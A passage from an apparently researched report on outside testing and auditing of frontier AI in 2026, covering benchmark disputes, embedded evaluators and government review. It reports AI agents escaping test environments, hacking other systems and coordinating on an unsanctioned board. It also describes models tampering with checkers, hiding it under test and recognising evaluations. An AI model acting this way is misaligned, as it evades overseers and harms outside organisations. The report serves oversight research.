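Epoch AI discloses more, having learned the value of disclosure from an argument over its best-known benchmark. Its *Funders* page lists a $22.7 million gift from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and investments in AI and chip stocks. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Google DeepMind also paid for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, and some Google DeepMind researchers helped write it. Epoch AI says that it holds full rights to the index and seeks full editorial independence when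 it accepts outside work.

### The FrontierMath dispute

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced a set of unpublished problems by more than 60 mathematicians. No model tested solved more than 2% of them. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to nearly all the solutions. Under the contract, Epoch AI, which developed the benchmark, needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI didn't explain who owned the problems until later, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

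OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate but wrote that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it ran its own test. For that test, Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI. The economist Paul Romer objected in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that OpenAI would still own those problems and see the questions. He had a point, because although any developer sees the questions once its model takes the test, one that has them in advance has time to work out the answers.

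In June 2025 Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, conceded in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". He promised that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks, offer developers equal access, and tell contributors and the public who was paying. The Erdős benchmark avoids the problem of exclusive access because its questions are public and nobody has the answers. But Sevilla's promises covered only future benchmarks, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, which is a reason for caution about the 97.6% it reported for Astra on the hardest tier.

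FrontierMath also had many more errors than Epoch AI first thought. In its 2024 announcement, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 in 20 problems were faulty. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems and dropped 12 of them. Epoch AI found and published these errors itself, which counts in its favour, but it took 19 months to release the corrections. Such mistakes are harder to catch in private test sets because outsiders can't see the questions, and only 12 of the 338 remaining FrontierMath problems are public.

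### Why the scores help buyers more than release decisions

Independent benchmarkers do most of their testing after release. Epoch AI has no test results of its own for models that companies use only internally, although a developer's staff may already rely on them. But OpenAI's launch post for Astra included Artificial Analysis's scores, and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before release, according to hugobowne's notes, *Epoch AI*. In 2025, Sevilla worried that confidentiality agreements would prevent Epoch AI from sharing what it learned from testing models before release.

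Testing through public access also means testing with the safeguards on. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists one entry as "Claude Fable 5 (with fallback)" because a weaker model answers some of the prompts. Buyers want that combined score because they get the same combination. But a release decision also depends on what the model could do if someone got round the safeguards, which a benchmarker with an ordinary account can't measure. Astra's standard safeguards, for instance, blocked almost all of OpenAI's tasks that involved writing demonstration attacks.

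Developers often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. A benchmarker who sees just the answer may be unable to tell whether the model worked it out or remembered it, or whether the model detected that it was being tested.

The choice of tests also limits what the scores can show. None of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main index measures how much a model can help with biological or chemical weapons, and its cybersecurity index covers finding and fixing flaws, not attacking systems. Vals AI has started to publish benchmarks on cybersecurity and on AI that improves itself, and Epoch AI has a cybersecurity version of the ECI. But if a model refuses the questions, its score will understate its ability on these tests too.

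## The case for outside assessors working inside the companies

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that research models had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. A benchmarker with a customer account could not have found this out. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credited the companies with reporting the incidents but pointed out that nobody outside them could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

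Many evaluators now argue that outsiders need to work inside the companies, because most of the evidence about risk is there, including unreleased models, training records, logs of how staff use the models, and the judgement of the people who supervise them. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, argues that testing the finished model is not enough, partly because staff often use a model long before its release. A model with aims its developer did not intend could do damage then, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and how staff respond to an alarm.

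The remaining reason is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model may recognise when it is being tested. A deceptive model could then behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that assessors need access to a model's internal workings, known as white-box access, to deal with this.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposal for outside audits led by Miles Brundage, argues that it won't be enough for developers to publish more. Many of the details are legitimately confidential, and most readers couldn't interpret them. Investors face a similar problem with company accounts, and they rely on independent auditors who read the confidential records and publish a conclusion.

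### From testing a model to auditing a company

Under the proposal, auditors would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

Auditors would examine the whole organisation, which would be the biggest change from current practice. An accurate test of one component can still mislead. For example, a model's safeguards might block every request for help with a pathogen, but the danger remains if the developer also keeps a poorly protected version without safeguards for its own staff. Auditors would therefore also look at training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and interview staff.

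Brundage and his co-authors describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far an audit's conclusion depends on the company's word:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company gives them. They can say whether that material supports the company's claims, but they may not learn what it left out. The proposal counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.
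- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information, so they rely less on the company's statements. They can also draw conclusions about risks across the company, including from models that only its staff use.
- **Level 3** leaves still less to trust. Auditors check more claims directly, across the company's systems and decision-making, and have a better chance of finding subtle errors. They still could not fully exclude deception.
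- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

The proposal recommends level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the proposal recommends that companies and funders pay for research and pilots.

This limits what auditors can promise for now, since a level 2 audit could still miss a deliberate fraud like Volkswagen's. Financial auditors have long had a similar problem, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. Publishing the level with each audit would at least let readers know how much assurance to expect.

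An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Under the proposal, each audit would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one no longer holds. Several co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that could expect more work under such a system. That is a reason to examine the costs closely, though it doesn't weaken the argument about confidential evidence.

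### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the best example so far of what deeper access can add. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the participating companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to specific non-public information, including how they used those models themselves. METR studied what the models could do, whether they acted as their developers intended, and how well the companies monitored them.

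METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, which is a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. This conclusion is tentative and concerns only what the agents could have done. But nobody could have reached it from public benchmark scores, because it depended on unreleased models and on how the companies used and monitored them.

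METR had much less access than an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes METR's tests of internal models among those that evaluators ran through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. These tests don't reach a developer's live systems. An assessor can learn from them that an agent is able to misbehave, but needs access to the company's monitoring to find out whether it would catch the misbehavior.

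In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The assessment was small, but it gave Anthropic a chance to fix the vulnerabilities before an agent exploited them.

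The second embedded assessment followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

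### The commitments of September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to embedded evaluators within a few days in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for AI development to slow down, with embedded evaluators as the first step. He wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to them because they were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

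None of this settled what "employee-like" meant. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executives of Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, whose own businesses depend mainly on testing from outside. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

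1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
2. **More than one view.** Each developer takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as security or intellectual property.
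4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that will continue if their findings are unwelcome.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The signatories want conditions like these written into enforceable standards. They cite AEF-1, an existing standard that defines a set of terms for outside evaluations, and name METR's Frontier Risk Report, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce among its early adopters. They also say that much more work is needed before embedded evaluators are effective.

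Charnock and colleagues want assessors present continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to give the assessors a specific reason. A named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response to the findings. Assessors could take serious unresolved problems to the board and later, if the company's own procedures failed, to the government.

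### Testing a developer's claims

An assessor with access still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from the developer's own safety claims and trying to verify or falsify them. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) applies this to scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. "Subversion" here means a model's attempt to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under control.

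| Claim | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training data, reward signals and checkpoints |
| Strong tests and attacks suggest that the model has no tendency towards subversion | The developer's test results, and new tests by the assessor |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of the model's work, and the alarms it set off |
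| People would detect subversive reasoning | The model's written reasoning, and tests of the monitoring system |

Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine whole training runs because tests of the finished model can miss problems that arose during training. For example, a developer might train a model on coding exercises and reward it whenever an automatic checker reports success, and the model might learn to tamper with the checker. If the developer then trains it to stop, it may learn only to avoid tampering when it appears to be under test. Someone testing the finished model may find nothing wrong, but an assessor with the training records can see the tampering and what the developer did about it.

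The claims also differ in how easy they are to settle. One clear attempt in the logs would refute the third claim, but a clean set of logs wouldn't prove it, because the monitoring might have missed an attempt. The third claim is therefore no more reliable than the fourth. This makes Apollo Research's design better at exposing false assurances than at confirming true ones. Exposing false assurances is also more useful in an outside check on a company that wants to proceed.

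### OpenAI's pilot

OpenAI's pilot, announced on 16 November, is the first large test of the September promises. For *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research is sending six people to work inside OpenAI for four months on its four claims. Transluce will spend six weeks there and, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, will check how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure used to train or test a model).

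METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. This work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like consulting than independent scrutiny.

The pilot meets the Forum's condition about using several organisations, but it falls short on access. OpenAI is offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what it thinks each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because the partners were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to do it, but concluded that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI didn't mention the pledge, and Mowshowitz noted that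 it presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Under the Accord, Reuters reported, six companies are also to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026). That might leave the team unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect them doing so.

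Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly what it could and couldn't examine. This matters because the team can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or the team can establish it independently. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for a week and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the team's conclusions, though readers might not learn what was left out.

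The first assessments also concentrate on training and internal use. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting there because outsiders have seen so little of either. But the pilot therefore adds little evidence on whether a released model could help someone make a biological weapon. For that part of a release decision, OpenAI still depends on its own tests and on outside testing like SecureBio's on Astra.

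### Secrecy and security

The Frontier Model Forum wants to limit assessors to the minimum necessary information, while the AI Evaluator Forum calls for them to have the same access as a senior employee. Wider access carries a risk of leaks and theft, but an assessor who sees only what the company considers necessary will rarely find a problem the company has overlooked.

Charnock and colleagues accept that on-site assessors would see more sensitive material than remote ones, sometimes by accident. They argue that working on site can still be the safer way to share a given document or system, because the developer can control the room, the computers and what leaves the building. The developer could also supervise the assessors and keep them away from unrelated work. These measures help protect things that people can copy, such as files and model weights, but they can't stop an assessor from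 remembering a training method. The researchers therefore also suggest vetting assessors and imposing a cooling-off period before they join a competitor.

A developer can also limit which assessors see which material. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive information only to part of the team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Apollo Research already restricts sensitive information to as few people as practical. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests that an AI system could analyse or summarise material too sensitive for any outsider to see. METR found AI agents unreliable during its investigation at OpenAI, so that idea needs caution.

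Cryptography may help with narrower problems. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to benchmark proprietary models. In principle, such an environment could hide a tester's private questions from the developer and the developer's model from the tester, but it wouldn't help anyone judge how a company's staff respond to an alarm.

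Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat factories, so commercial secrecy doesn't rule out this kind of access. But many of those inspectors work for governments and have a legal right to enter. An AI company that invites assessors in can narrow their access, as Apollo Research says OpenAI did.

Companies also worry that assessors will uncover something embarrassing or unlawful. Charnock and colleagues treat this as a risk to manage, and propose agreeing in advance on how to publish findings and what to do if a court demands the assessors' records. Companies are entitled to fair procedures, but the public has an interest in learning of such problems, so the possibility of finding them is a reason to let assessors in.

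Redaction is harder to get right. Charnock and colleagues propose giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while assessors keep editorial control and tell readers whether the cuts affected the conclusions. Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI similarly can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion. Almost everything about how a frontier model is trained could count as confidential, so even a rule that sounds narrow could allow extensive cuts.

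### Whether access produces evidence

Another objection, summed up in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), is that companies can let assessors in and the public may still learn little of use. METR's investigators, for example, spent six days at OpenAI but had too few people and too little of the relevant data. Longer assessments and larger teams would help.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) values outside evaluators but thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Developers do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but even an auditor with complete access would find it hard to tell whether training has simply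 taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

Apollo Research's design is a partial answer, because it gets developers to commit to specific claims that evidence could contradict. But some of the wording is still loose enough that two competent assessors could disagree about whether a set of tests was "strong".

Cotra proposes making the evidence public, because the field can't develop standards from judgements that nobody else can examine. Publication conflicts directly with the protections for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues' quarterly reports, with findings, supporting evidence and uncertainties, are a reasonable compromise as long as redactions stay rare. If OpenAI removes the evidence behind one of Apollo Research's conclusions, other researchers can't check it. They would have to trust Apollo Research much as they now have to trust OpenAI, although Apollo Research has less to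 gain from a favourable result.

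## The case for government testing and legally required audits

A law could take away developers' choice about which evaluators get access and what they see. Some supporters of such a law want public bodies to test the most capable models themselves. Others want to make developers hire private auditors, much as listed companies must hire accountants to audit their books. The two ideas are compatible. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, has sections on both the government's testing centre and independent verification.

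### What a government can add

Governments know things about attackers that private testers don't. Testing whether a model is dangerous requires first working out how a person would use it to do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute says that doing this in detail often takes highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and the people who might follow them. For example, a private firm can discover that a model writes working attacks on a certain industrial controller, but perhaps only an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group has spent a year trying to get into the power stations that use that controller.

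A public tester also does not need the developer's fees. The institute argues that independence matters both in choosing which risks to test and in running the tests.

Governments also answer to voters, unlike the OpenAI leaders who decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a comparison with cars, for which a US federal agency runs crash tests with dummies, publishes the data and sets national safety standards.

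The case for private audits is partly practical, since the law would require them without the government having to recruit all the testers. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behavior much.

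### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute has tested models since November 2023, before and after release. It gained its early access by working with companies, not by legal order. Its first account of its methods describes three levels of testing, each of which it would start if the one before produced a worrying result:

- **Light** tests run automatically and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
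- **Standard** tests add manual work, such as new attacks on the safeguards and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- **Elevated** tests can include experiments in which people attempt tasks with and without the model, and take several weeks.

The institute called these levels an ideal it was still working towards. They help explain why it ran out of time on Astra. The institute also studies how scores change with the compute budget.

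Its American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its testing has also depended on agreements with developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave CAISSI's parent institute access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements didn't cover every frontier developer or require anyone to tell the public about the tests.

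CAISSI is also small. It gets $10 million a year, which is about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News.

### The June executive order

In May 2026 the White House invited AI executives to watch the president sign an order on testing frontier models, then cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system and give China the lead. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the government's time with a model to 30 days, from up to 90 in the leaked draft.

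Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) sets up a three-step review. Agencies develop a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

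The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and a public launch may come later. The order also covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

Developers don't have to take part. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". As the Congressional Research Service points out, this leaves gaps if a major developer declines, and the order provides no new money for the work. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order had the right structure for regulating AI but should have been mandatory.

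### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls, a much stronger power. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The two are the same underlying model, but Fable was on general sale with safeguards, while a smaller group of customers had Mythos with some of those safeguards removed. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

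As Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the directive took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the directive didn't require that.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It called the method narrow and said that other models on the market could do the same things without a bypass. A company that has just had to stop selling a product will tend to see the reason as minor. But Anthropic also said that the US government and the UK institute had both helped to test those safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, officials had already had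 a chance to examine the model, and their tests hadn't settled whether it was safe enough to sell.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
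- report malicious activity to the government

The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch".

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. At the government's request, OpenAI first released it to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The broad launch was approved about two weeks later.

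Anthropic said in its June statement that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The export-control directive was a poor substitute because it dealt with foreigners, while the concern was a weakness in the safeguards that a user of any nationality could exploit.

### What European and state laws require

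Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and may request access to the model, including its source code. It can do so when a company's documents aren't enough to show compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) that the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August. It can restrict a model's sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

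| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks | The Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Developers must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but needn't use any |
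| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to California's | An independent audit every year from 2028 |

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) goes further on outside testing. Signing is voluntary, and signatories use the code to show that they comply with the Act. They promise to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. It could show that it searched with a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. If it found none, it must treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides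 whether the risk is acceptable. These exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to judge whether they apply.

The Commission may soon use its powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. But The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's powers would be weakest before release, when developers test their most dangerous models.

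The Illinois audits are the first that any US state has required, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They will mainly check whether a company followed its own safety framework. An auditor could catch OpenAI if it skipped a test it had promised to run, but would have less basis for objecting to a capability threshold that OpenAI had set too high. A model could also come out months before the next audit, so the audits would help keep developers honest over time but wouldn't be a check on each release.

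### The White House Accord

The companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September made four voluntary commitments without deadlines. On 3 December they agreed to some deadlines. By the end of December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then they are also to announce a plan for technical controls, partly to stop models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date.

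Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before the auditor had examined anything. The wording also doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor may see, or whether anyone outside the company will read the findings. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may begin without standards to apply. According to ABC News, the administration hasn't said how it will monitor any of this.

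The accord is still worth having, because it puts all six companies on record as accepting outside auditors, something trade associations fought in Illinois. But it is much weaker than a legal duty, because a company could hire a friendly auditor, give it little access, and still say truthfully that it had kept its promise.

### Political pressure

On paper, CAISSI is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar report from The Information that three senior officials were to move and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The commerce secretary,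 Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to co-manage the centre six months earlier.

The centre also lost a new director in April, within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and Congress began asking why in August.

Critics fear that officials might soften or bury findings to please the industry. The president gave them some reason for this fear in May, when he said he had postponed the testing order because he didn't want anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. Officials could also be pressed to treat a company too harshly. The administration had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, when the two fell out over defence work, and in June it forced the company's models off the market. The security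 concern may have been real, but outsiders had no published test result to judge it by.

Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It needs both. But a better-funded tester that publishes nothing would do little for public confidence, even if the government learned from its work. The UK institute is also part of a government, so the problem isn't only American. Legally required private audits offer some protection, because an auditor working under Illinois law doesn't report to the White House.

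### A secret test

The administration reportedly finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August and declined to publish it. On 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare, Conner (2026) said it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it, and asked whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, the UK institute, the better funded of the two public testers, could lose its early access to American models.

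Developers may also learn little about the government's assessments. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order lets officials share assessments with them only "as appropriate" and sets no deadlines for a reply. A developer that disagreed with the decision to treat its model as covered would have few ways to challenge it.

It makes sense to keep the tests themselves secret, because published attack tasks would help attackers and developers could train their models on them. But most of the framework is procedure, which doesn't need the same protection because publishing it wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rule, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The government could also say which models it had tested and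 whether it had asked for changes.

### Too few experts and too much delay

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft order, admitted that CAISI might not have the resources for it. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had counted six model releases in one three-month period. At that rate, and with 90 days per review, CAISI would have about six models under review at any time. The final order's 30-day limit would reduce that to about two. But the UK institute's most thorough tests take several weeks, so 30 days leaves little time for a second round of testing.

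Private audits draw on the same small pool of experts. That is a reason to give people time, as Illinois did by starting its audits in 2028. It is a bigger problem for the White House Accord, under which six companies had four weeks to find auditors. Governments can also pay for more testers. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

Delay puts a developer at a disadvantage in a close race, since a company that submits to review ships later than one that doesn't. So far the delays look bearable. Anthropic's models were unavailable for less than three weeks, and OpenAI waited about two weeks to launch GPT-5.6 fully. Mandatory review would remove that disadvantage, because every company at the frontier would have to wait.

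### A licence in all but name

Critics with quite different politics now say the voluntary system works like licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) drew that conclusion in June, after the action against Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. In August, Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a developer that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat any government request as an order. Lutnick's own words support this view. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes him as saying his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

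The order promises only that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise a licensing requirement, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose export controls. Sacks was therefore right that a licensing system might follow, but blocking the order wouldn't have prevented it, because the export controls didn't depend on the order.

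Conner worries mainly about abuse. Without public rules, a president could approve one company's model and hold back a rival's, or give only one political party early access. He has no evidence that either has happened, and he accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* objects more broadly that the order fits a habit of governing by executive discretion instead of ordinary rulemaking.

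Frazier and Rozenshtein answered part of this before the order existed. They wrote that without a settled process, officials would still get access to models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case. They also predicted that after an AI-driven cyberattack, a White House under pressure would improvise something worse. The events of June support their argument, because the government improvised within two weeks of signing an order that was supposed to provide a process.

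The critics mostly want the government to have some role. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic, which has lost more from the present system than any other developer, also wants the government to be able to block releases, provided a statute sets the terms. Lyons's objection that government approval offers false security is a good argument against treating a government test as a certificate, but a weaker one against testing. A law could require developers to hand over their models for examination and publish the main findings without asking any official to declare the models safe.

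## Do published scores hold up when others rerun the tests?

Much of the case for outside testing depends on a suspicion that developers' scores are too high. Outsiders can check this for many benchmarks, because the questions are public and anyone with an account can run them again. Four things can make a published score misleading:

- Someone made a mistake, as OpenAI did with Astra's health tests. People who rerun a test can make mistakes too.
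- The developer used settings that others don't use, such as a special harness, a higher reasoning level or a more generous marking rule.
- The developer published only its most favourable tests, runs or versions of the model.
- The test itself is faulty. A rerun may then match the published score exactly, and both will be wrong.

### The September 2026 coding scores

Within a few days in early September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all launched models and published scores on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI notes that its makers wrote the tasks from scratch, which limits the chance that a model saw the solutions in training. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, put the launch figures side by side:

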